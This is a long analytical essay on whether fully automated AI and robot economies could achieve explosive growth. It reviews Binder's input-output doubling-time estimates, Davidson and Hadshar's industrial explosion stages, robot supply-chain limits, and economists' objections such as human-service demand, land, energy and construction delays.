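A simple calculation makes robot growth look much faster than that. Binder calculates that a robot that costs $30,000, doing work that now pays a person $30 an hour, would do about $260,000 worth of work a year if it ran around the clock, and would repay its price in about six weeks. If its owner could keep spending the earnings on more robots at the same price, the number of robots would double every six weeks and rise about 400-fold in a year.

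The sum holds only for the first robots. As in the simple robot economy, each robot earns less once labour is no longer scarce.

The price of $30,000 is also too low for an economy that doubles its robots quickly, as Davidson and Hadshar explain in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note. If a robot factory lasts ten years, each year's robots have to cover only a tenth of its cost. But an economy that doubles every year has to pay for a second factory out of the first year's production, which makes the factory cost per robot ten times as high.

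In their own calculation, a $100,000 robot does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Counting new factories and the extra cost of building them quickly lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. They then cut that estimate to about a year or less, because AI would do the mental work that now makes up part of a robot's cost.

### A worked example with two industries

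Robot factories also need steel, electricity, chips and machine tools, so the industries that supply these have to double too. A made-up economy with two industries shows how to add up what they all need. A machine shop needs half a machine and one tonne of steel to build one machine a year. A steelworks needs one machine to make one tonne of steel a year. Both use the same kind of machine, a tenth of the machines wear out each year, and neither industry employs any workers.

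In the machine shop alone, each machine makes two more a year. But those two contain two tonnes of steel, which takes two more machines in the steelworks, so it really takes three machines to make two. An economy with 300 machines should put 100 in the shop and 200 in the steelworks. It then makes 200 machines a year, of which 30 replace worn-out ones and 170 are additions:

growth = 1/(½ + 1) − 0.10 = 57% a year

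The bracket is the number of machines that both industries together need to build one machine a year. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles every 15 months. This pace is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest it can grow if it reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries.

| Change to the example | Growth per year |
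|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| The machine shop works twice as fast | 70% |
| Steel takes twice as many machines | 30% |
| Each machine needs a robot that is a tenth as costly to build | 51% |
| Each machine needs a robot that is as costly to build as the machine | 23% |
| New machines wait a year before they start work | 36% |
| The shop has 200 machines and the steelworks 100 | 23% at first |

Doubling the speed of the machine shop lets the economy copy itself only a little faster, because most of the machines are in the steelworks. For the same reason, a robot that earns back its price in weeks does not make the whole economy double in weeks.

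With hundreds of industries, the same accounting has to hold for every product:

output = inputs used up + replacement of worn-out capital + growth rate × capital in use

A computer finds the highest growth rate at which the condition can hold for all of them at once, and the mix of industries that goes with that rate.

### The American tables

The figures for a real economy come from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 2017.

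Binder sets out his calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026. He combined the 2017 tables, which cover about 400 industries, with official data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds and how quickly they wear out. He also added the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industry relies on, which raised the capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

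He then replaced all labour with two new industries, robots and data centres. In his central case, a $30,000 robot does the physical work of about four full-time employees because it can work around the clock. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and does the mental work of 130 employees.

The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a complication to the rows above it, and the columns differ in how intensively plants operate.

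| | As now | Full production | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| With costlier mining and energy | 16 | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| With construction delays | 18 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| With some output consumed | 36 | 28 | 26 | 15 |

"Full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means staffing plants day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to run between the last two columns. He assumes machines wear out at the same rate however hard they run. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour growth rate would fall by about 2.5 percentage points in the emergency case and 9 points in the last column, which would lengthen the doubling times only slightly.

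The row for delays assumes that equipment waits one month on average before it produces anything, and that buildings wait six months. Builders add materials gradually, so an average wait of six months corresponds to a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Even if buildings waited two years on average, the 11-month doubling time in the second row would rise only to 17 months.

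Consumption slows growth far more than construction does. With a saving rule like the one in Latham-Proença's example (last row), growth falls to between half and three fifths of its maximum. If plants also run only as hard as they do now, the economy grows by 26% a year, just short of explosive growth.

Binder's August 2026 article gives a shorter doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That is exactly twice a ten-month doubling time, so it seems to leave out construction delays and depletion. A little over two years, which includes both, is a better reading of his results for plants that run day and night.

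He thinks competition would push saving up. Two countries might start out equal, each able to grow at a rate of 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, the first has twice the production of the second after two years. That is a good reason for governments in an arms race to save more, but the argument applies less to households that own shares and want to spend the income.

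Results are similar for other rich countries. Using coarser data covering 45 industries, Binder found that doubling times with free labour ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 years across 16 countries, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data had problems. The American figure from the same data is 1.3 years. He could not find reliable figures for China, the largest manufacturer.

### Building up from today's economy

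Today's economy resembles the last row of the two-industry example, with too much capital in the wrong industry. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction almost 20%, compared with 5%. Binder reports that robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so most of the build-out is heavy industry.

To find out how long it would take to get there, he modelled a planner who decides how much each of 71 industries produces and invests, without letting consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy makes little of them now. Utilities, mainly electricity, take the longest because power plants need a lot of capital and the industry is already large. Everything needs energy, so he uses utilities to measure the size of the economy.

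| Time until utilities output reaches | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants run as now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Plants run day and night | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times don't include construction delays. If new capital takes half a year to come into use and the economy saves half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3, even with plants running day and night. With a one-year delay and a saving rate of 30%, the first doubling takes almost seven years. Scrapping offices and shops to reuse their parts saves a few months at most, because people still use most existing capital and much of the rest is housing.

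A planner who knows what to build from the first day is a generous assumption, but a slow start would delay the boom by less than it might seem. Suppose investors put a fraction f of GDP each year into a separate automated sector, which grows at a rate g by reinvesting everything, and whose capital is worth k years of its output. The sector matches the old economy, and so doubles total output, after

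years = ln(1 + g × k/f) / g

With g at 0.6 and k at 3, investing 13% of GDP takes 4.5 years, while investing 0.1% takes 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output.

In the short run, Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machine tools and builders. The prices of physical goods would rise before they fell, and factories might hire more people while the boom lasted.

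*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) provides a separate check on the first few years by studying robot supply chains. It assumes that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027 and that people, not AI, manage the expansion. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought all the reducers produced today, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year.

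Denain and Rivière conclude that producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. In Binder's model, the economy has more than 20 million robots about four years after full automation, which would require annual production at roughly the top of that range. The two estimates are therefore compatible, but Binder's leaves little room for setbacks.

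Denain and Rivière also looked at wartime production. During the Second World War, annual growth in American fighter aircraft output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber output grew faster, but building that industry from almost nothing took four years. These cases show that output of one complex product can more than double every year. They are weaker evidence about whole economies, because aircraft makers took over existing car factories, and an entire economy can't take over factories from outside itself.

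### Changing the production methods

All these figures assume that each industry keeps its 2017 methods. Binder considers this conservative because firms designed those methods around people who were expensive to employ. With methods better suited to robots, his central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months, still assuming that everything is reinvested.

The most certain gain comes from dropping things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With fast construction, that alone brings the doubling time to about nine and a half months. Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, but he attributes only about a third of the differences between plants to things AI could fix, so the resulting gain is little more than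 10%.

Older production methods could raise growth more. American industry has replaced workers with machines for decades, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per unit of output. As a result, the economy's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour is nearly free, a steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be a better investment than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. When Binder allowed each industry with comparable data to use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017, the calculated growth rate rose substantially.

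An economy that doubles within a year also has little use for a machine that lasts thirty years, so it would build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. This is the least certain part of the estimate, because the limits on how cheaply firms could build each type of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The eight-month end of the range is better supported than the four-month end, which depends on several uncertain gains working together.

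### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide what they call an industrial explosion into three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace them in fully automatic factories, and finally very small machines build things at the scale of atoms. Binder's main calculation corresponds to the second stage.

In the first stage, AI watches people through cameras and microphones, advises each of them and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. A shorter version of their argument, *The industrial explosion*, says it could happen "within a few years". They multiply three gains:

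- The best workers in a firm produce up to twice as much as the average worker.
- The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
- Office workers whose jobs AI has taken could double the number of manual workers.

The product is twelve, which they round to ten. This estimate is probably too high. Official figures on American plants suggest that better management yields much less than a threefold gain. The gains also overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. In the usual Cobb–Douglas function, doubling the number of manual workers without adding equipment multiplies output by only about 1.6.

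For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar prefer a different method to the payback calculation. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital. If all that value took the form of new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Doubling could take longer because complex factories take time to build and the estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but automatic factories could shorten it by running all night. Davidson and Hadshar think AI could also make the capital two to four times as productive, which brings their estimate to about one year.

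Their agreement with Binder is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because they credit him and a colleague with suggesting this method. Their calculation also covers only manufacturers and leaves out the mines and power stations that supply them. In the two-industry example, leaving out the steelworks more than tripled the growth rate. Binder's estimate is better because his tables include the whole supply chain.

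Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Across the economy, costs halve after production doubles about three times, and they expect robot costs to halve after one to five doublings. If the number of robots doubles once a year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the formula gives a singularity after six years.

They stop well before that, at doubling times of days or weeks. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complex things can copy themselves that quickly. But animals don't have to make steel or computer chips, so this is weak evidence about industry.

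### Prices, metals and trade

Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. He thinks the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This objection is fair because the calculation assumes full automation. Other objections concern the calculation itself.

The tables hold every industry's purchases in fixed proportions, but prices would change enormously during such a boom, and firms could change what they buy in response. That freedom should raise the maximum growth rate, because a firm that can still use the 2017 method will normally switch only to something better. Some inputs would also get cheaper with experience. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that the cost of a robot falls by 20% with each doubling of production, as it has for solar panels.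 A thousandfold increase in production would then cut the cost from $100,000 to about $10,000.

Mining is the main exception, because the old method stops working once the good ore runs out. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today. Binder estimates that an economy five times as large would have to mine 0.25% ore, which takes twice as much equipment per tonne of copper, and that one ten times as large would have to mine 0.15% ore, which takes 3.3 times as much. Below about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains in the rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

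However, aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Because metal mining is such a small part of the economy, he expects scarcer ores to lower the growth rate by only about two percentage points. Some rarer metals, such as the dysprosium in powerful magnets, would be harder to replace.

Oil is a bigger problem, since too little remains to build an economy five times as large. Replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power at the costs expected in 2030 lengthens the 11-month doubling time to about 17 months. Solar panels with four hours of battery storage lengthen it to 18 months, and a grid that relied on solar power would need more storage.

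The tables measure everything in dollars, but prices as such do not affect the result. In the two-industry example, doubling the price of steel doubles the dollars that the machine shop spends on it, but the steelworks then needs half as much capital per dollar of output, and growth stays at 57%. The difficulty is that a dollar of "machinery" can mean an excavator or a tool for making chips, and a growing economy may need a different mix from the average.

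The capital data make this worse. They cover only about 70 broad industries, and Binder gives each of his 400 industries the capital needs of the broad industry it belongs to. He therefore assumes that chip factories need as much capital per dollar of output as the rest of the electronics industry.

The calculation also assumes an economy with no foreign trade. This holds for the world as a whole, but a single country would have to keep importing or build the industries it lacks. The supply chain for AI chips runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, as Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* points out, and no one country could copy it quickly.

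### Chip factories and the cost of AI workers

Chips may be the hardest product to double every year. The most advanced ones depend on a few extremely complex machines, such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Wafers take about 90 days to pass through a factory, and a new factory needs lengthy adjustment before it produces many working chips. More money may not shorten these steps much.

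Binder doubts that chips would hold back an economy that already had the right mix of industries. Chip production needs only a small share of the economy's capital, and the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip factories earlier. But he has not studied the question in detail, and he accepts that his broad industry categories could hide a bottleneck. His argument is also weaker for the first few years, before those extra factories exist.

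The number of chips the economy needs depends on how much computing each AI worker uses. At Binder's central figure for computing per worker, replacing 100 million workers takes about 6 million AI chips. The central figure relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith that a million billion operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each AI worker needs a hundred times as much computing as the central figure, replacing the same number of workers takes about 600 million chips.

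Binder plays this risk down in the August article, writing that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth. But in his earlier results, a tenfold increase in both costs lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants running as they do now.

He expects the cost of AI labour to fall quickly after the first capable systems appear, as it has for tasks that AI can already do. If so, expensive computing would delay the boom by a few years at most. But if computing needs stayed a hundred times as high as in his central case, the pattern of his results suggests that growth would probably be below 30% a year, even with cheap robots and all output reinvested.

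## Which objections come down to doubting that robots can work on their own?

Some objections to explosive growth assume that robots will keep needing people, and others would still apply if robots could do everything. We can tell them apart by supposing that robots and AI can do every job as well as a person and more cheaply, including running companies, repairing broken robots and checking other machines' work. An objection that would no longer apply in that case comes down to doubting that machines can work on their own.

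The growth formulas don't separate doubts about robots' abilities from other objections. Shulman points out in the 80,000 Hours interview that economists can fit nearly any limit on AI into an argument about the Baumol effect. People might keep doing a task because robots are clumsy, because the law requires a person or because customers prefer one. The formulas represent all three cases with the same number, the share of tasks that people do, but better engineering would fix only the clumsiness.

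### Jobs that machines supposedly can't do

Shulman often hears that an economy with unlimited research would still need marketing, management or entrepreneurs. He replies that these are jobs too, so AI that can learn every job could do them. He expects companies to use AI for management early, because they would put scarce computing power where wages are highest. Most American jobs that pay over $100 an hour are in management or require detailed technical knowledge.

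Jones writes that people must still decide "what hypothesis to test", but doesn't claim that they will always have to. Choosing hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so this objection also disappears if machines can do every job.

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss supervision as part of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to do what people intend. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist. If developers can't fix this, people have to check the output wherever facts matter, and machines can't take over that work. The objection fails the test because a machine that needs constant checking does not do the job as well as a reliable person.

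People might also distrust capable AI and deliberately make it less independent, keeping the important decisions for themselves. That would limit growth even if the AI could make better decisions than people, so this part of the alignment objection still holds.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it quite plausible that alignment problems would prevent explosive growth if people kept 25% of tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks was about one third. But with those numbers, their formula gives an eightfold rise in output, and elsewhere they consider a rise that large enough for explosive growth if it happens within a decade. An eightfold rise averages at least 30% a year only if it takes no more than about eight years, so whether growth is explosive depends on how quickly machines take over the other 75% of tasks.

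Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggested that firms may be reluctant to replace their chief executives, whose slow decisions would then hold everything back. Shulman answered that executives and politicians already sign off on work by their subordinates, and that a legal requirement for human approval could become a rubber stamp. A real review, however, takes as long as a person needs to understand the decision. If the law required real reviews, they would slow growth however good the AI was, so this objection is about regulation rather than what machines can do.

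Wiblin also thinks adoption is slow today because firms lack managers who know how to use AI. He expects this obstacle to vanish once AI can manage, because firms could then let it work out how it should be used, and adoption could speed up abruptly. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast episode *AI in 2040* says AI is already spreading extraordinarily fast and the roadblocks people expected have not appeared so far. But giving office staff a chatbot takes much less reorganisation than handing a factory over to robots.

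### AI without hands

Another objection accepts that AI could do all mental work, including controlling robots, but denies that anyone can build robots with bodies capable of physical work. Truck drivers load and unload as well as drive, and plumbers, electricians and carpenters work with their hands. This objection fails the test too. Shulman argues that output would rise enormously even if the objection were correct.

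In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described how people could do physical work under an AI's direction. An untrained worker would wear a smartphone on a headset, and an AI would watch, listen and explain each movement. Even in a factory, he said, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. He supposed that physical motion makes up about 10% of work. If AI did the rest, a rich country could increase its manual labour about tenfold by moving people out of offices and giving factory workers more physical work.

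He expects large gains in poorer countries as well, because AI would provide the skills they lack. Average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn more than $100,000. He thinks AI guidance could raise typical workers' productivity five- or tenfold, ignoring the time it takes to build new tools.

The tenfold increase depends heavily on the 10% figure. In Jones and Tonetti's example, physical work earns half of all labour income, so moving everyone into it would only double the physical workforce. They count work as cognitive only if a remote worker could do it with a computer, so a plumber's whole job counts as physical. Shulman counts only the plumber's movements as physical and leaves the diagnosis to AI. His division makes sense if AI can guide a beginner through skilled work, but some of a plumber's skill is manual. People who now spend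 a tenth of the day on physical work may also be unable to do it all day. A tenfold increase is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

Eventually everyone able to work would be doing physical work, and human labour would limit growth again, though at a much higher level of output. From then on, output could grow only as fast as better tools and guidance made each worker more productive. If the limit was ten times today's output, the economy could grow by 30% a year for almost nine years before reaching it.

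Shulman expects people to use those years to build robots. The car industry makes more than 60 million cars a year, and he calculates that the same weight of machinery would make about a billion human-sized robots. However, weight is a poor guide to whether there would be enough precision parts, and the special gears in robot joints are much scarcer than steel.

### The sorting

The table sorts these and the other objections on Erdil and Besiroglu's list. The last column shows how likely they think each one is to prevent explosive growth.

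| Objection | If robots can do every job | Erdil and Besiroglu's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will still need human managers, marketers and entrepreneurs | No force | Not on their list |
| AI has no hands | No force | Not listed separately |
| Someone must supervise unreliable machines | No force | Unlikely, as part of alignment |
| Firms lack the people to integrate AI | No force | Not on their list |
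| Automation will be slow, especially in robotics | No force | Unlikely |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | Almost no force | Very unlikely |
| People will restrict AI they don't trust | Survives | Unlikely, as part of alignment |
| Regulation will slow AI | Survives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy and other inputs are hard to increase | Survives | Unlikely |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Survives | Unlikely |
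| Research may be harder than expected | Survives | Very unlikely |
| Consumers prefer work done by people | Survives | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits restrict growth | Survives | Very unlikely |
| Some physical processes can't go faster | Survives | Not listed separately |

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the record of earlier inventions makes explosive growth unlikely from any given invention, such as fusion power. But robots that can do every job would let investors increase the supply of labour, which electricity and computers did not. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the objection about earlier inventions adds nothing once the other objections have been answered.

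If we assume that robots can work on their own, six of the nine objections that Erdil and Besiroglu list keep their full force, two lose all or nearly all of it, and the alignment objection holds only in part. Shulman describes the nine as the objections that Erdil and Besiroglu heard most often from economists. If so, it is wrong to dismiss economists' scepticism in general as a failure to imagine capable robots.

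Erdil and Besiroglu rate every objection as unlikely or very unlikely to succeed, but they put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming that AI able to do most or all tasks arrives. If nine independent objections each had an 8% chance of being right, the chance that all were wrong would be only 47%. The real objections are not independent, because large numbers of AIs very good at solving problems could get around several obstacles at once, which makes it more likely that all nine are wrong. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it unreasonable to put the chance of explosive growth below 20%.

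### McCluskey and Jones on when robots will arrive

Peter McCluskey, who writes Bayesian Investor, traces "approximately all" of his disagreement with Jones about growth to the year in which robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. McCluskey expects this around 2030, and he reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, while Jones's fastest simulation gives 13%.

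The gap in dates is probably even wider than McCluskey thinks. If automation continued at the historical pace that Jones and Tonetti estimate, people would still do about 13% of tasks in 2045.

Jones and Tonetti list work that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth requires, which would include electrical work but not professional sport. He argues that robot software can already learn about as well as people and mainly needs more data and computing, which leaves fairly ordinary hardware engineering as the main constraint.

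Coey instead attributes the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links. These weak links are tasks that people still do, so the two explanations largely agree.

McCluskey says that Jones's model should produce his growth forecast if it uses his assumptions, but he gives no simulation. A rough check is possible. Once machines do everything in Jones and Tonetti's model, output is proportional to capital, and their numbers for saving and wear give

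growth = 0.20 × (output per unit of capital) − 0.05 + (yearly improvement in machines)

Output per unit of capital starts at 0.4. If robots take over everything in 2030 without changing that figure immediately, growth depends heavily on how fast machines improve:

| Improvement in machines | Growth in 2030 | Growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% a year, as in the slow simulation | 7% | 11% |
| 10% a year, as in the fast simulation | 13% | 27% |

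Growth rises over the decade because better machines produce more per unit of capital. Automated research, cheap robots or more saving would raise these rates further. The check supports McCluskey's forecast if machines improve as fast as computers have, but not if they improve at the historical average. Much of his disagreement with Jones is therefore about when robots will arrive, but probably not all of it.

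### A forecast that may be right

An objection that comes down to doubt about robots may still be correct. If robots still need people in 2060, economists who predicted slow growth for that reason will have been right. Shulman says, fairly, that it is not economists' business to declare a technology impossible because it would be economically important. But many economists claim only that capable robots will take a long time to develop, and a growth model can't disprove that.

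Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily than expected in GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation. Someone who doubts that robots will soon work on their own could accept that result and still reject the model's assumptions about automation.

The test also assumes that robots are cheaper than people. A robot could do every job without help and still cost too much to replace many workers. The number of robots matters too. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, even with software as efficient as a human brain. Doubts that capable robots will be cheap or plentiful are about costs and production, but the test wrongly groups them with doubts about autonomy.

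### Degrees of autonomy

Robots that can do 95% of tasks may have a very different effect on growth from robots that can do all of them, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model eventually slows if people permanently keep doing even a few per cent of tasks.

A robot might also be able to do every job but need a person's help 5% of the time. One person on duty could then look after 20 robots. If h is the share of a robot's working time that requires a person,

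largest number of working robots = number of people available to help / h

At h = 5%, the economy can have 20 robots for each helper, and at 1% it can have 100. With a fixed number of helpers, the limit on the number of robots rises by 30% a year if h falls by 23% a year, halving in a little under three years. Explosive growth is therefore possible before robots are fully independent, as long as they keep needing less help. If h stops falling at 5%, the economy can't have more than 20 robots per helper, and human labour limits growth again.

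### Late robots and slow automation

Doubts about how soon the robot economy will arrive don't refute the model behind it. The Conversable Economist post about Jones's essay predicts modest effects "for a decade or two at least", which is compatible with explosive growth later. If robots able to do every job arrive in 2070 instead of 2030, the model predicts much the same boom, delayed by forty years.

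Slow automation can make the boom weaker as well as later, because it spreads the gains over a longer period. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of output rising 10,000-fold over 80 years, which averages about 12% growth a year. To average 30%, the same rise would have to happen within 35 years. They find it implausible that full automation could take as long as 80 years after AI starts to affect the economy, and think 30 to 40 years is the longest it is likely to take.

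They also argue that most of the growth would come near the end, because the last tasks to be automated limit how much the others can add to output. Whether this produces explosive growth depends partly on what happens to displaced workers. Suppose machines take over 2.5% of all tasks each year for 40 years and do a hundred times as much of each, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level.

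| | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 years | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| After 30 years | 3.9 | 14 |
| After 38 years | 17 | 83 |
| After 40 years | 100 | 100 |
| Fastest growth in any year | 248% | 28% |

If freed workers stay idle, the last few tasks hold output down until machines take them over, and output more than triples in the final year. If the workers move to the remaining tasks, those tasks never become as scarce, so growth is faster early on but never reaches 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu write that it is difficult to construct a scenario with full automation but no explosive growth, but the case where workers move is such a scenario during the transition.

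The example leaves out growth from building more robots, which could still exceed 30% a year once machines do every task.

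## Which objections remain if robots can do every job?

Robots that can do every job would still need land, energy, buyers for what they make, and governments willing to allow them. Of the remaining objections, government refusal is the most likely to keep growth below 30% a year from the start. Most of the others limit the economy's eventual size, and it could grow explosively for a decade or more before reaching those limits. Erdil and Besiroglu give an objection they call "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth a 10–33% chance of doing so, and a "very unlikely" one a 1–10% chance.

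### Customers who prefer people

Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that people could keep many face-to-face jobs however good robots become. For example, machines can already make excellent coffee, but many customers still pay for a person to operate them. The article argues that the same could be true of childcare, because young children need affection and may not form a healthy bond with a robot.

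The economist Samuel Hammond also discusses baristas in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). A barista in Washington, DC, earns about $17 an hour before tips, while the average wage in India is $2–3. Hammond explains that people in Washington are rich enough to pay for human service, and that rising incomes keep creating such demand.

Shulman doubts that such preferences would last. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he answers the claim that nobody would ever want a robot nanny by arguing that a robot could look after a child day and night, draw on experience with millions of other children and handle a medical emergency. It also wouldn't get lazy when the parents left the room. If incomes were roughly equal, a human nanny would charge about as much per hour as the parent earned, and few parents would work day and night to pay for one. Billionaires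 similarly don't take turns waiting on one another at dinner, although they could.

The point about cost is weaker if a few people own most of the robots, because they could easily afford human nannies. The point about quality holds only if children would do well with a robot, and there is no evidence on that yet. It is safer to assume that some demand for human service will last and to ask how much of it would be enough to hold down growth.

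If the amount of human service stays fixed, total growth at any moment is roughly

growth = (1 − h) × g

where h is the share of spending that goes to human services and g is the growth of everything else. If robots increase everything else by 60% a year, human services keep total growth below 30% only when they take more than half of all spending.

The Baumol effect could raise human services to half of all spending even if they start with a smaller share. Suppose they start at 10%. If the elasticity of substitution σ between human services and everything else is 0.5, they reach half after about five years, when output has risen fivefold. If σ is 0.7, they take eleven years, and output rises 43-fold. In both cases, growth is explosive until they reach half.

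Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how far output could eventually rise if everything except human services became unlimited and all the freed workers moved into those services.

| Share of tasks that people want from people | Rise in output at σ = 0.33 | Rise in output at σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold |

They consider 5–10% of tasks and an elasticity of about 0.7 realistic, and rate this objection very unlikely to succeed. The shares are guesses, but even the smallest rise in the table is enough for eight years of 30% growth. The table assumes that people keep working, but Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Understanding AI that people would probably work much less if everything were cheap. Human services would then be scarcer and the rise in output smaller.

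### Land, energy and waste heat

An economy with a maximum size can still grow fast before reaching it. Suppose output can never exceed 100 times today's level, and the growth rate falls in a straight line from 60% a year to zero as output rises to that ceiling. Growth then stays above 30% a year until output has risen 50-fold, which takes about eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far the economy is from its limits on land and energy. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. In one passage they say that sunlight supplies about 1,100 times the energy people use, and in another 10,000 times. The table assumes that the economy never uses either resource more efficiently than it does now.

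| Resource | Room for growth | Years to use it up at 30% growth | Years if output doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land to build on | 67-fold | 16 | 6 |
| Energy, lower figure | 1,100-fold | 27 | 10 |
| Energy, higher figure | 10,000-fold | 35 | 13 |

They round the room for growth to a hundredfold and conclude that growth could still be explosive if full automation took 20 years or less. That limit is slightly too long, since a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year. The rise would have to happen within seventeen and a half years to average 30%.

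Erdil and Besiroglu also try a cruder method. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since early farming, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped keeping pace with output. A statistical rule for events that have happened once then gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the chance is lower and call a bottleneck "unlikely", partly because they can't identify an input that would run out so soon. But they accept that they may have overlooked one, and that the boom might be short or stop before growth reaches 30%.

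Shulman expects waste heat to be the hardest limit to get around. All the energy an economy uses ends up as heat, and the Earth can radiate only so much into space without becoming uninhabitable. He estimates that the planet could sustain about a million watts per person, compared with a few thousand today. That would run 10,000 robots per person if each used as much power as a human body. To grow further, industry would have to move into space.

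Land would probably become a problem well before heat. Solar panels that turned a fifth of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about two fifths of the planet's surface, oceans included, to supply a million watts per person. Much of the land counted as unused is farmland, forest or somebody's property. Minerals are a smaller obstacle. Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining barely slow growth.

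Ben Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, told Understanding AI about a different kind of limit. Self-driving cars can't get people across a crowded city much faster, because there is only so much road. Ege Erdil replied that the economy will reach such limits even at today's growth rate, so explosive growth would only make it reach them sooner. Korinek expects much of the growth to come from better and newer products instead of greater quantities. Erdil gives the example of a flight that is no faster but far more comfortable.

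### Processes that take a fixed time

Adding robots can't shorten every process. Concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength, crystals take time to grow, and a study of how brains develop over 80 years takes 80 years. Shulman calls such delays the one real exception to his reply about bottlenecks. Human population growth used to keep up easily with technology, but pregnancy and childhood limit it to about 4% a year, and that limit began to matter once technology advanced that fast. Processes that can't be sped up could similarly limit how fast the number of robots grows.

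A delay matters more the faster the economy would otherwise grow. If all new capital takes T years to start producing, and the economy would grow at rate G without the delay, growth falls to

g = G × e^(−g × T)

with both rates compounded continuously. An economy that would double every year without delays grows by 56% a year with a one-year delay, 41% with two years, 34% with three and 29% with four. Waiting could therefore prevent explosive growth in this economy only if the average delay for all machines and buildings was nearly four years.

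Real delays are much shorter than that. Binder's averages were six months for buildings and one month for equipment. When he gives each industry its own delay in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, the continuous growth rate rises slightly, from 63% to 68%. He notes that delays would slow growth more in his faster scenarios.

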